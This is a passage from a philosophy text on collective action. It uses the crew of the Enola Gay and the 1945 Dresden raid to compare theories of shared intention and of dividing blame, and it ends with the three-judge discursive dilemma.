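Michael Bratman supplies that condition and tries to do without a special kind of intention. He treats intentions as parts of plans, which people fill in as they go along. His conditions for a shared intention, applied to the Enola Gay, are roughly as follows.

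1. Each man intends that they bomb the city.
2. Each intends that they do so because of one another's intentions, and by way of detailed plans that mesh, which means that all the plans could succeed together.
3. All this is common knowledge among them. Each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, their plans don't mesh. Much of the crew's training was meant to make their plans mesh. Tibbets had to begin a diving turn of 155 degrees as soon as the bomb fell, or the shock wave might have destroyed the plane, so his plan had to fit Ferebee's to the second.

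Duzenbury's mistake shows why Bratman requires people to *intend* that their plans mesh. Duzenbury's plan to clear the bomb bay didn't fit with Parsons's plan to arm the bomb there. But it would be odd to say the two weren't acting together, since Duzenbury would have left the containers alone if he had known what they were for.

The men didn't need to have the same reasons to act together. Members of rival parties can pass a law together even if each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. Tibbets wanted to shorten the war. Lewis presumably wanted that too, and he had also packed condoms for the party after the mission.

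Secrecy matters more to the third condition. At take-off it was common knowledge among the crew that they were going to drop an enormously destructive bomb on a city, but not that the bomb was atomic. Philosophers often say that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. So the crew could share an intention to destroy a city before they shared an intention to use an atomic weapon. Ludwig (2007), in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics*, denies that acting together on purpose requires common knowledge at all.

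David Velleman raised a difficulty about the first condition. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, so a person can intend only what they take to be up to them. Whether the Enola Gay bombed Hiroshima was hardly up to Nelson, a twenty-year-old private who worked the radio. And if it had been up to him alone, the action would not have been shared. Bratman replies that people can intend things that depend on what they can safely predict. Someone may intend to get a tan at the beach this afternoon, even though that depends on the sun shining. Nelson could likewise predict that Tibbets and Ferebee would do their parts, without denying that they would do them freely.

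This reply shows that Nelson *could* have intended the bombing, but not that he did. A man under orders may intend to work the radio properly and only expect the bombing to follow. Bratman designed his theory for small groups without a chain of command, and in later work he offered his conditions as sufficient for sharing an intention without insisting that they were necessary. Christopher Kutz's idea of participatory intention may better fit someone who intends only his own part. The discussion of the bombing of Dresden covers how this idea bears on blame.

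### Gilbert: what the men owed one another

Suppose Ferebee had seen the bridge he was aiming for and refused to drop the bomb. As his commanding officer, Tibbets would have had grounds to complain. Van Kirk did not outrank Ferebee, but he might also have felt entitled to say that Ferebee had let the crew down. Someone in Washington who badly wanted Hiroshima destroyed would have been disappointed, but could not have made quite the same complaint.

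Margaret Gilbert thinks that this entitlement is essential to acting together, and that Bratman leaves it out. In her best-known example, Jack and Sue are out for a walk together, and Jack gets so far ahead that Sue can't keep up. Sue has a right to rebuke him, which suggests to Gilbert that he owed it to her to notice and slow down. Gilbert explains this obligation as the result of a joint commitment, which people create when each openly expresses readiness to commit themselves with the others. Each then owes it to the others to do their part, and nobody can withdraw or change the plan without the others' agreement.

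Bratman accepts that such obligations are common but denies that they are essential to acting together. He imagines a pillager and a plunderer who raid a village together. The plunderer isn't looking very hard for loot, but he can hardly have an obligation to look harder. Many people think the bombing of Hiroshima was a crime. If they are right, it is hard to believe Ferebee owed it to anyone to drop the bomb, yet the crew certainly acted together. Where there are obligations, Bratman explains them by a general moral principle that we should live up to expectations we have deliberately created in others.

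Gilbert answers that joint commitment creates a special kind of obligation, which is not moral and which binds even people whom the others have forced to join in. This answer is consistent, but it makes these obligations less weighty than the word "obligation" suggests. If Ferebee morally ought to have refused to drop the bomb, then he ought to have refused, even if he owed it to his crewmates in Gilbert's sense to drop it.

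Gilbert's theory also fits a military crew badly because the parties to a joint commitment can cancel it if they all agree, as Jack and Sue can agree to go home. Twelve airmen could not release one another from a bombing mission. Tibbets had picked the crew, and they owed their duty to fly to his superiors. Kuznick quotes him as saying that he had orders to kill any man who refused a cyanide capsule if the Japanese shot them down, although Correll reports only that he meant to offer the capsules. Gilbert can reply that men under orders may also be jointly committed, and airmen do commonly feel that they owe one another a great deal. But if orders and meshing plans would have been enough for the men to bomb Hiroshima together, then the joint commitment did not make their action joint.

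### Ludwig: one bombing with several agents

After the bomb fell Tibbets announced, "Fellows, you have just dropped the first atomic bomb in history." Forty years later he said of himself, "I just dropped the damn thing." Ludwig would read the first sentence as he reads "They lifted a piano" on its collective reading, with one event and several agents. Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, gives a fuller version, which also mentions what each person did to bring the event about. Let *e* and *f* range over events, and *x* over members of the crew. In simplified form, "the crew bombed Hiroshima" means:

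- ∃*e* (*e* is a bombing of Hiroshima, and
- ∀*x* ∃*f* (*x* did *f*, and *f* brought about *e* in the way that the verb "bomb" requires), and
- no one outside the crew did anything that brought about *e* in that way).

The phrase about the verb matters because people can cause things without doing them in the relevant sense. Macbeth caused Banquo's death by hiring assassins, but he didn't kill Banquo. If anything excludes President Truman and the physicists from those who bombed Hiroshima, it is this same phrase.

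On this analysis, Tibbets's claim was strictly false because he said "I" when he was not the only agent of the bombing. Ferebee, at least, was another. Brutus can't say "I built a boat" for the same reason.

Johannes Himmelreich criticised a simplified version of Ludwig's analysis, which doesn't require the subject of a singular sentence to be the only agent. On that version, if the crew bombed Hiroshima together, then each of them bombed Hiroshima, including Shumard, the assistant flight engineer. Ludwig replied that the fuller analysis doesn't imply this. It includes the only-agent requirement, so Shumard can be an agent of the bombing even though "Shumard bombed Hiroshima" is false.

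Nothing so far requires anyone to intend anything. On Ludwig's view, Searle's graduates may help humanity together, just as the two people chatting in a doorway block it together. They do so together *intentionally* only if each intends that they do it by following a plan they share. Ludwig illustrates the need for a shared plan with two colour-blind painters who both want a house to be red. Each believes that the other wants it green, and each secretly puts red paint in the other's green can. They have the same aim and even the same method, but no shared plan, because each thinks he is tricking the other.

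The crew does not seem to have been in the painters' position, although Tibbets kept a lot from them. He withheld how the bomb worked, but he didn't mislead them about what they were going to do with it. The men had the same plan in mind, though some knew it in less detail.

Caron is a more awkward case. He manned the plane's only guns, and no enemy fighter came near. If he did nothing that helped to bring about the bombing, then on Ludwig's analysis it is false that the whole crew bombed Hiroshima. Ludwig discusses puzzles about members who seem not to contribute, but still requires every member to be an agent of what the group does. Guarding the tail could count as a contribution, even though it turned out to be unnecessary. But then the mechanics who serviced the engines contributed more, and it is hard to say why they were not among the bombers. It may be better to admit that we use "the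 crew" loosely. "The crew ate at six" can pass as true when one man skipped supper. This makes the boundaries of the group vague, but it gives no reason to add a further agent beyond its members.

### Is the crew itself an agent?

None of these four philosophers' accounts requires the crew to be an agent with a mind of its own. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, thinks the usual theories of joint action are biased towards individuals. He argues that some agents are irreducibly social and have intentions and beliefs of their own.

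1. An agent can intend only to do something itself.
2. An action can fulfil only the intention of the agent who performs it.
3. No member of the crew performed the bombing of Hiroshima.
4. So the intention that the bombing fulfilled was not any member's intention, and must have been the crew's.

Bratman avoids this conclusion by holding that people can intend *that* something happen, including something that a group does. Stoutland objects that this is a technical notion, invented to get the result Bratman wants. The only ordinary sense he finds in it is from Wilfrid Sellars, who held that to intend that something be the case is, roughly, to intend to do what is necessary to make it so.

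But that sense may be all an individualist needs. Ludwig gives the example of Jim, who intends that Sue sit next to Bill at a party. If Sue happens to sit there, Jim gets what he wanted but hasn't carried out his intention. He carries it out if he puts two chairs near where they are talking and they take them. In the same way, Ferebee's intention that the crew bomb Hiroshima was an intention to contribute to the bombing himself, as part of their plan, and he fulfilled it by aiming and setting the release. The bombing can then fulfil each of the twelve men's intentions through that man's own actions, and no further intention remains that would have to belong to the crew itself.

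Stoutland also appeals to the unity of what groups do. The harmonies of a string quartet cannot be divided among the four players, so he concludes that the quartet performs one action, which no single player performs. He compares this with a writer's movements over many days, which are a miscellany until we know that they were all part of writing a paper. Similarly, a log entry, a dial setting and a 155-degree turn have little in common until we know that the crew was bombing a city.

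He is right that the bombing explains the details, and not the other way round. Ludwig could agree, since on his analysis too there is a single bombing. But the inference from one action to one agent is doubtful. Van Kirk corrected the course because he knew the plan and wanted it to succeed. Once we have explained what he and the others did in this way, it is unclear what the crew's own intention would add.

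A third argument is that a group needs no brain to have beliefs. Stoutland agrees with List on this, but for a different reason. He thinks that to ascribe a belief to someone is to describe them in a way that makes a difference to what they do, not to identify an object inside the head that pushes the body around. We can describe a quartet or a company in that way too. Even if he is right, there seems to be no fact about what the crew of the Enola Gay believed about the bomb at take-off beyond what each man believed. Two or three men knew what it was, a few had guessed, and Stiborik thought it was a large blockbuster. Stoutland has a better example in a company whose sales target is a compromise that no manager favours, and the next section discusses cases of that sort.

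There is also a reason to distinguish group agents from joint action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student whose physics grant exists because the United States wants to beat the Soviet Union in the space race. The student is part of the country and helps, but cares only about a career and a mortgage. If the United States is an agent, its members evidently needn't share its aims. People who act together, however, must share an aim, at least to the extent of being committed to what they are doing. So even if we discovered that a group was an agent, that would not explain how its members act together.

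### Orders, roles and replacements

Stoutland distinguishes two kinds of social agent. Plural agents, such as friends who move a piano, form by acting together and usually don't outlast the action. Collective agents, such as a senate, outlive their members and have offices whose holders can decide and speak for the group. He admits the line between the two isn't sharp, and a bomber crew is close to it.

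The Enola Gay's crew had ranks and fixed jobs, and it could continue when its members changed. The Nuclear Museum describes the men who flew to Hiroshima as a modified version of Crew B-9. Lewis normally commanded that crew, but Tibbets took the pilot's seat and brought in Ferebee and Van Kirk, who had flown with him in Europe. So "the crew" can mean either Crew B-9, which existed before the mission, or the twelve men aboard on 6 August. Those twelve bombed Hiroshima. B-9's usual navigator was not among them, and nobody would call him one of the bombers just because his unit flew the mission.

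A crew isn't an agent just because it survives a change of members, since a river also survives a change of water. French also looks for procedures for choosing a course of action, and the crew had very little to choose. An order of 25 July directed the 509th Composite Group, Tibbets's unit, to drop the bomb once the weather allowed. Truman later wrote to the historian James L. Cate that the final decision had been his. General Curtis LeMay decided when the weather was good enough, and Tibbets could choose only among three cities. If a structure of authority can create an agent, the air force or the United States is more likely to be one than the twelve men in the plane.

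Command does add a way to settle what everyone will do. Velleman asked how each of several people can intend an action that none of them controls. In a bomber, one man has the authority to decide, and the rest can base their plans on his decision.

The flight to Nagasaki three days later shows this in harder conditions. A different crew, under Major Charles Sweeney, was short of fuel and facing heavy cloud. Sweeney and the weaponeer, Frederick Ashworth, consulted the bombardier and agreed to drop the bomb by radar if they had to, although their orders were to aim by sight. In the end the bombardier found a hole in the cloud. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that the decision to allow a radar drop was made on Ashworth's responsibility. Several men had discussed it, but the service wanted to assign responsibility to an individual, and could do so without treating the crew as an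 agent.

People who obey an order still intend what they do, though it can be tempting to think they do not really act. The order can be their reason for intending it, and may affect how much we blame them. When Truman asked Tibbets in 1948 what he thought about the mission, Tibbets said, "I think I did what I was told," and Truman told him to refer any critics to the man who had sent him. But Tibbets had spent eleven months planning the flight, and he said in 1975 that he was proud of how perfectly it had worked.

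### What is left of Margolis's argument

The crew were twelve people who acted with plans that fitted together and under orders from other people, and this seems to account for everything that happened aboard. The crew is therefore no counterexample to the claim that only individuals act, and Margolis can deny that there are collective agents without denying that people act jointly.

On Ludwig's analysis, "the crew bombed Hiroshima" is literally true because of what the men did. Margolis does have to concede something here. In the reconstruction of his argument, talk of what a nation or a company intends is a figure of speech, and it would be natural to extend this to a crew. He would do better to say that some sentences about groups are literal and refer only to people.

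The case also does not depend on Margolis's premises about interests. The views and plans of the twelve crew members explain the bombing without treating the crew itself as a thirteenth agent, so we need not ask whether the crew, as distinct from its members, had anything to gain or lose. Someone who thinks that companies are agents can accept this, because a company may make decisions that its members' own views and plans do not explain so easily.

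## The bombing of Dresden: sharing out blame when no one made a difference

Hundreds of aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945, and the city would have burned just as badly if any one of them had not flown. So each airman could later say, truthfully, that he had made no difference. By contrast, Hiroshima would probably have survived that morning if Thomas Ferebee had refused to release the bomb. Anyone who thinks the Dresden raid was a crime has to explain why making no difference doesn't excuse the airmen, and how much blame each of so many people deserves.

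### The raid

On the night of 13 February 1945 the Royal Air Force sent 796 Lancaster heavy bombers and nine light Mosquitoes to Dresden, according to the RAF Museum's *On This Day In History*. They attacked in two waves, three hours apart. By the time the second arrived, German night fighters would be out of fuel, and firemen and rescue workers would be in the streets. The aircraft dropped 1,478 tons of high explosive and 1,182 tons of incendiaries, and the fires grew into a firestorm. The Americans sent 311 bombers the next day and 211 more the day after.

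Estimates of the number of dead range from about 20,000 to 500,000, and a few people have said a million. According to the City of Dresden's *Dresden historical commission publishes final report* (2015), the commission's researchers collected almost 60,000 records from cemeteries, register offices and courts, and concluded in 2010 that the raids had killed up to 25,000 people. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Dresden police had reached about the same figure within a month of the bombing.

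People disagree about whether the raid was wrong. Christopher Kutz, the philosopher who made it a standard example, calls it strategically worthless and thinks this was almost certainly apparent at the time. The Wilson Quarterly's *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* points out that the city contained military targets and that the attack resembled others of that winter. But the planners were aiming at more than those targets. A briefing sheet for one squadron's bomb aimers, the IBCC Digital Archive's *Bomb aimers briefing 13 February 1945* (1945), gives the purpose as "to burn an enemy industrial area" and names a sports ground as the marking point. If the raid was justified, there is no blame to share out, so Kutz's puzzle arises only for those who think that burning a city full of civilians was wrong.

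### Why each airman seems to have an excuse

Kutz (2000), in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, argues that people produce the gravest harms of modern life together, and that individuals rarely make a difference to them. If people are accountable only for the effects they produce individually, then no one is accountable for these harms.

In the Dresden case Kutz counts a thousand planes and 8,000 airmen. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk that Kutz gave, adds that 999 planes would have killed exactly as many people. (These round numbers fit the British raids and the next day's American raid taken together. The night raids alone involved about 5,600 men, if each Lancaster carried its usual crew of seven.) Two common-sense principles then seem to excuse every one of them:

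- **Individual difference.** I am accountable for a harm only if something I did made a difference to whether it occurred.
- **Control.** I am accountable for a harm only if I could control whether it occurred, by producing it or preventing it.

Both principles work well enough in ordinary life. A party guest who stayed in the kitchen is not to blame for a vase that someone else broke in the hall. But a wireless operator over Dresden can appeal to them too. If he had reported sick, the city would have burned anyway, and he could have done nothing from his seat to save it.

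The same problem arises in small groups. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, imagines three people who conspire to stab a fourth to death. In one version, it takes all three wounds to kill the victim. In another, each wound would have been enough on its own. In a third, any two would have been enough, so no single wound was necessary or sufficient, and each attacker can say that the victim would have died even without his wound. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse from an attacker, which is a reason to doubt the two principles before acquitting the airmen.

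### Doing one's part

Kutz replaces the two principles with what he calls the Complicity Principle. As Lawson sets it out, I am accountable for what others do when I intentionally take part in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. I am then accountable for the whole of what we do together, however much or little difference I actually make.

To take part intentionally, a person needs only a participatory intention, which is an intention to do his part in something collective. His part is the task he ought to perform if the group is to succeed. This requires much less than the theories of shared intention that fit an aircrew. It was enough that a gunner in the second wave over Dresden did his job as part of the raid, and that the others had the same goal. He didn't have to know who had flown in the first wave, or adjust his plans to theirs. Kutz sets the requirement low so that criminals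 can't escape blame by keeping one another uninformed, and officials can't escape it by saying that they were only doing their jobs.

Kutz gives the example of a picnic for which you buy the wine and I buy the cheese. Each of us is the exclusive author of one purchase, but each is also an inclusive author of the picnic, since each can say "we did it". In the same way, a bomb aimer was the exclusive author of the release of his own bombs and an inclusive author of the burning of Dresden. His purpose links him to the fire, because he had made the project his own, and so in Kutz's view the other crews' acts expressed his will as well as theirs.

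A participatory intention does not settle how much someone is to blame. Kutz (2000), in *Complicitous Accountability*, says that it meets only a "threshold condition", which makes the person accountable in some form. The form depends on their relationship to the victims, the onlookers and the other participants. Levine thinks that nobody should accuse the individual airmen of homicide, but that they owe regret, self-scrutiny and remembrance, which someone at home in Iowa that night does not. The wireless operator of one Lancaster wrote in his diary, "I felt very sorry for the people of Dresden." If Kutz is right, he owed more than the pity a newspaper reader could also have felt, because he had helped to bomb the city.

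But people who want to avoid blame can describe their intentions narrowly. A navigator might say that he only meant to find the way. On one navigator's surviving log from that night, his superior wrote "A very good sortie", referring only to the navigation. Pauer-Studer raises this difficulty in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology funded by the Defense Department, which will probably use it in weapons. He argues that she can't sincerely separate her research from its purpose, because what she does makes sense only as part of the larger project. Pauer-Studer replies that some people deceive themselves very well. She would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her work is coherent, given the rules and aims of her institution.

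This test catches the navigator, since the only reason to find Dresden that night was to bomb it. But it may not catch a bomb aimer whose briefing called the target an industrial area. He may honestly have believed that he was attacking factories, in which case his description of what he was doing would be mistaken but not evasive.

### Making no difference and still being a cause

The philosopher Björn Petersson thinks Kutz gave up on causation too quickly. Kutz imagines a bomber telling the survivors that he did not cause their suffering, because it would have happened without him. This inference assumes that an effect would not have occurred without its cause. Petersson argues that the inference fails whether or not that assumption is true.

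1. Suppose the premise is false, as the legal philosopher Michael Moore holds. Then the fact that Dresden would have burned anyway does not show that this bomber was not among the causes.
2. Suppose a cause does have to make some difference. The philosopher David Lewis suggested a more careful version of this requirement: without the cause, the effect would not have happened, or would not have happened at the same time or in the same way. Without one Lancaster's incendiaries, the fires would have started at slightly different moments and in slightly different places. So the bomber meets this requirement too.

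One objection is that almost anything would pass this test. If a pilot's mother had not posted the letter he carried in his pocket, the raid would have differed in some tiny detail. Petersson answers that he offers the test only as a necessary condition for being a cause, so passing it does not prove that someone is one. He needs to show only that the bomber cannot rule himself out.

Bomber Command's experience supports him. Nervous bomb aimers tended to drop a few seconds early, and the next crew, encouraged by their fires, tended to drop earlier still. According to the RAF Museum, this "creep back" stretched for 30 miles on one Berlin raid, and planners learned to put the aiming point on the far side of a city so that the bombs would creep across its centre. One crew could therefore affect where other crews' bombs fell.

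Petersson also complains that the example mixes up the claims that each man's contribution was nil, that it was tiny, and that no one could perceive it. Even a tiny contribution makes some difference. An eight-thousandth of 25,000 deaths is about three deaths, and no one would call a man's part insignificant if he had killed three people on his own.

He also has a counterexample. Two gunmen who know nothing of each other shoot the same man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference to whether the man died, and neither had a participatory intention. If making no difference means not being a cause, Kutz has no way to blame either of them. The trawlers that emptied the cod grounds off Newfoundland raise the same problem on a larger scale. Kutz devotes a separate chapter to harms that people cause without acting together, so the example doesn't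 refute the Complicity Principle, but it does suggest that causation must still play some part in blame.

Petersson seems to be right that the airmen helped to cause the fire and the man in Iowa did not. But this settles only who might be to blame. Petersson accepts that a person's commitment to a joint project can make a very small contribution highly blameworthy, which is close to what Kutz wanted to say. They still disagree about people who join in but contribute nothing.

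### An intention with no effect

Suppose one Lancaster's bombs failed to release. Its crew intended to do their part but caused none of the damage. By Kutz's principle, they are still inclusive authors of the firestorm. In *Complicity and the responsibility dilemma*, Jensen (2018) denies that an intention with no causal effect can make anyone liable.

He criticizes an argument about whom it is permissible to kill in war. If soldiers become liable to attack by helping to cause an unjust threat, then many taxpayers are liable too, because they contribute about as much as a lot of soldiers do. A contribution test strict enough to spare the taxpayers also spares most of the soldiers. Saba Bazargan used Kutz's idea to distinguish the two groups, since soldiers act on an intention to take part in the war and taxpayers generally don't. He supported this with the case of a lookout who falls asleep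 during a bank robbery in which the robbers kill two witnesses. He says she bears some liability for the deaths even though she contributed nothing.

Jensen replies that the lookout probably did contribute, because robbers who think someone is keeping watch are bolder. He therefore changes the case so that everyone, including the lookout, knows for certain that she will be asleep, and her presence encourages nobody. She no longer seems liable for the killings, except perhaps because she could have called the police beforehand and didn't.

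But the change removes the lookout's participatory intention as well as her causal influence. A person can hardly intend to keep watch when she is certain that she will be asleep, and she has no part to play if nobody expects anything of her. So Kutz can keep his view and agree that the revised lookout is not to blame.

Jensen's case of a firing squad is a better test. Five gang members shoot an innocent prisoner, but one of them unknowingly has a practice round in his rifle. Jensen thinks it would be permissible to kill this man to stop the shooting, but only because he leads a reasonable observer to expect that he will kill. That explains why someone could shoot him in defence of the prisoner, but not whether he shares the blame for her death, since the other four killed her. Jensen can say that the man is to blame for an attempt, and the same would then go for the crew whose bombs stuck.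 How much this matters depends on whether an attempt that fails by luck is any less bad than one that succeeds.

### More power, more care

Everyone involved in the cases so far meant to do the damage, but *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility* (Miller 2021) opens with a raid in which no one did. During a just war, a dozen pilots bomb a town that contains a military stronghold. The planners wanted each plane to carry a third of a full load, but a typist made a mistake in the order, and the officer who should have checked it had fallen ill. Standing orders tell pilots to release every bomb they carry. Fog hides the town, and the enemy has jammed the radios. The pilots destroy the town and kill thousands of civilians.

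It seems inadequate to blame all this on a typing error and fog. Philosophers who believe in group agents would blame the air force itself, but Miller thinks we should look harder at the individuals. People can do much more harm in a group than alone, so they owe others more care when they act in one. Those with the knowledge and authority to change the group's rules have a further duty, which Miller calls caretaker responsibility, to make sure the rules are safe. The likely culprits here are whoever let the check depend on one officer's health and whoever ordered pilots to drop all their bombs regardless.

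One reason for the higher standard is that a group's rules apply many times. A driver can ignore a one in a hundred million chance that a spare part will fail dangerously. A manufacturer that buys a million of those parts faces about a one in a hundred chance that at least one will fail that way. Miller also objects that blaming the group and spreading the blame evenly over its members would burden the pilots and shield the officers.

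This is persuasive about accidents, but it has a limit. Sometimes everyone may have taken as much care as anyone could reasonably ask, and then Miller's standard leaves nobody to blame. Miller claims only to explain most cases. (Whether companies produce more stubborn ones comes up with the ferry disaster.)

The bombing of Dresden followed a rule that the men with caretaker responsibility had examined and wanted, so it was not an accident of this sort. In February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to attack the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. The next day Charles Portal, the Chief of the Air Staff, wrote to make clear that the aiming points were to be built-up areas and not, for instance, dockyards or aircraft factories. If the rule was wrong, the men who wanted it are more to blame than the crews who followed it.

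### Four ways for a group to be liable

Joel Feinberg distinguished four kinds of group liability in 1968, and they help show when each rule for dividing blame applies. The examples from 1945 are not his.

1. *Liability without fault.* Members have to answer for a harm although they did nothing wrong. If Britain had compensated the survivors of Dresden, taxpayers who had opposed the bombing of cities would have paid too.
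2. *Fault that did not contribute.* Many people share a fault, but only some of them cause the harm. On the same night Bomber Command sent 326 Halifaxes and some other aircraft to an oil plant near Leipzig. Their crews would presumably have bombed Dresden just as readily.
3. *Contributory fault of each member.* Every member was at fault, and every member's fault helped to produce the harm.
4. *Contributory fault of the group but not of each member.* Feinberg's example is a train on which a lone gunman, Jesse James, robs a carriage full of passengers. Together they could have overpowered him, but no single passenger was at fault for declining to go first.

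Equal shares suit liability without fault, because there people are dividing a bill. They are much harder to defend as a rule about blame, since a taxpayer who campaigned against the bombing would deserve as much blame as Portal. Anyone who thinks that only character matters has to blame the Leipzig crews as much as the Dresden crews. Petersson's condition rules that out because the Leipzig crews did not help to burn Dresden, though they may have had the same fault.

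If the raid was wrong, it was mainly a case of contributory fault by each of the people who planned and flew it. There are two rival rules for dividing the blame among them. Jan Narveson, who blames only individuals, favours shares in proportion to what each person contributed. Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that each participant can be fully responsible, because full responsibility is not the same as sole responsibility.

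### Shares, or the whole for each?

To divide blame by contribution, we need a way to measure contribution. One obvious measure is the weight of bombs dropped, which averaged about 3.3 tons per aircraft on the night raids. By that measure the Mosquito crews deserve hardly any blame, because their main job was to drop coloured markers. But the markers showed the Lancasters where to bomb, so the Mosquito crews did more than most to determine which streets burned.

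Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, has a more basic objection to dividing blame by contribution. In his example, ten men share an intention to kill someone and beat him to death with equal blows, all of them necessary. On that view, each man is responsible for a tenth of a death, and nobody is responsible for the killing that all ten intended. The men could also have reduced their blame by recruiting more attackers, and with a million, each would have almost none.

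Ludwig concludes that each member of the gang deserves as much blame as if he had acted alone, because he intends what a lone killer intends, which is to bring about a death according to some plan. The only difference is that his plan includes what the others will do. Every killer relies on something outside his control, such as a working gun or a victim with regular habits, and a gang member relies on the other members' blows in the same way.

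Using more force than necessary doesn't excuse the killers either. Suppose the blows of any nine of the ten would have been enough. Ludwig compares this with a gunman who always shoots his victims with two pistols at once. Nobody would excuse him on the grounds that one pistol would have been enough. Ludwig also imagines ten men who suffocate someone by standing on his chest, when four would have been enough. The weight of all ten killed the victim. Likewise, the fire that destroyed Dresden came from all the incendiaries that fell, including those the planners could have spared.

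In some cases, blame does depend on how much each person contributed. If an armoured car overturns and twenty bystanders each pocket $1,000, each is to blame for $1,000, not $20,000, because they have no joint plan and the total loss is only the sum of separate thefts. The Dresden case is different because the crews had a joint plan and a firestorm is more than the sum of separate fires.

Ludwig's rule is that each person is as much to blame as if he had acted alone. It may seem monstrous that this could give a twenty-year-old wireless operator the whole blame for up to 25,000 deaths. But a person acting alone can have excuses, such as ignorance or fear, so the men can differ in how much they are to blame even though the blame is not divided among them. Ludwig leaves aside rank, orders and the delegation of tasks, all of which matter a great deal in an air force.

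Ludwig's extension of his argument to side effects is more doubtful. In one example, ten men filling an aquarium tank for a bonus notice that a toddler has fallen in, and they keep filling it. Ludwig holds that they are as responsible for the death as if they had intended it. That seems right in this case, but many people think that a pilot who foresees civilian deaths while attacking a railway yard may be less to blame than one who wants those deaths, or not to blame at all. A bomber crew that believed it was attacking factories would rely on this distinction.

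### The rules in numbers

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that falls between no responsibility and full responsibility. A person whose act helped to cause an outcome gets the score

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made that person's act decisive. If a candidate wins by eleven votes to none, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by six votes to five, each voter on the winning side scores 1.

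In a simplified version of Dresden, there are 800 bombers, each counted as one person, and all of them drop their bombs. The city burns if at least 700 drop, a threshold invented for this example. One bomber would be decisive only if exactly 699 of the other 799 dropped, so 100 of them would have to hold back. *k* is therefore 100, and each bomber scores 1/101, or just under 0.01. The table compares this with the other rules, and with a raid in which only 700 bombers fly and all of them drop.

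| Rule | Each bomber's score if 800 drop | Each bomber's score if 700 drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual difference | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 1/800 | 1/700 |
| By contribution, with equal bomb loads | 1/800 | 1/700 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/101 | 1 |
| Full blame for each (Zimmerman, Ludwig) | 1 | 1 |

The Chockler-Halpern scores of 800 bombers add up to nearly 8, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The measure improves on the individual difference principle because it gives every bomber some responsibility and the score falls gradually as spare bombers join the raid, from 1/2 each with 701 bombers to 1/51 each with 750.

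As a measure of blame, however, this is open to Ludwig's objection about the gang. It would let a commander make his crews nearly innocent by sending more aircraft than he needed. Chockler and Halpern partly avoid the problem by defining a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility score a person should have expected given what they believed beforehand. A pilot who thinks it equally likely that 700 or 800 bombers will drop has a degree of blame of about one half, the average of 1 and 1/101. In a firing squad of ten where no one knows which one rifle is loaded, only the man with the live round has any responsibility for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

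The simplified model of the raid leaves out rank. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, had suggested Dresden as a target but dropped no bombs himself. We can add his order to the model. If the crews would not have gone without it, and nobody else would have given it, then the fire depended on his order and he scores 1. The Master Bomber, who directed the attack from the air, had a code word for abandoning it, so his decision not to use it could also score 1. A fuller model can therefore represent the power that comes with rank, but not the duties that come with it.

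The score depends on what a person knew only insofar as it affected his uncertainty about what would happen. A bomb aimer who believed he was burning factories gets the same score as one who knew he was burning homes, if both had the same expectations about how many aircraft would drop their bombs. The score does not depend on willingness at all. British aircrew were volunteers, but a man who refused to go on flying risked disgrace for "lack of moral fibre". A man who flew because he dreaded that disgrace gets the same score as one who enjoyed the work.

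Skerker (2020), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Action*, judges people by these missing factors: their power, knowledge, intention and motive. He compares two mechanics. Archer has eagerly joined a genocidal militia and repairs its trucks. Baker services helicopters on an aircraft carrier, and nobody tells him where they are going. One of the helicopters bombs a hospital. Skerker holds Archer as responsible for the genocide as the men who do the killing, but holds Baker responsible only for his repairs, because a large organisation keeps most of its members from knowing what their work is for. The Dresden crews fall somewhere between the two. They served a large organisation and went where it sent them, as Baker did, but like Archer they knew what the others were about to do. The mechanics who serviced the Lancasters were more like Baker.

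### Whether any blame is left for the group

If each participant already bears full blame, it is hard to see what blaming Bomber Command would add. Ludwig holds that it would add nothing, because a group's responsibility must consist entirely of its members' responsibility. Otherwise, he argues, blaming the group would be pointless, since it would give no member a reason to behave differently. But Nixon's position in 1969 suggests that blaming a group could give its members a reason to repair harm they are not to blame for.

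List (2019) takes the opposite view in *Group Responsibility*, where he holds that some organised groups bear responsibility that does not reduce to the responsibility of individuals. Dresden does not support this view any more than My Lai supported Cooper's, because Portal, Harris and the crews all did what they meant to do, and together they can bear all the blame the raid deserves.

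## A committee that votes: when a group's view is not its members' view

The men who ran Bomber Command wanted Dresden burned, but a group can also decide something that its members reject. Stoutland's company, whose sales target no manager favours, comes close, but its target is easy to explain as a compromise. If three managers want targets of 8, 10 and 15 per cent and settle on the average, each may sincerely intend the company to aim for 11 per cent because they could all agree on it. More strangely, a court or committee can contradict itself even when every member reasons correctly.

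### Three judges and a contract

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in 1986. The philosophers List and Pettit borrow one of their examples in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002). Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

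| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 1 thinks the defendant kept a valid contract. Judge 2 thinks there was no valid contract, though the defendant's conduct would have broken one. But the majority's answers are inconsistent, because they imply that the defendant broke a valid contract and isn't liable. This can happen because different pairs of judges make up the majorities. Judges 1 and 3 find a valid contract, Judges 2 and 3 find a breach, and only Judge 3 finds both.

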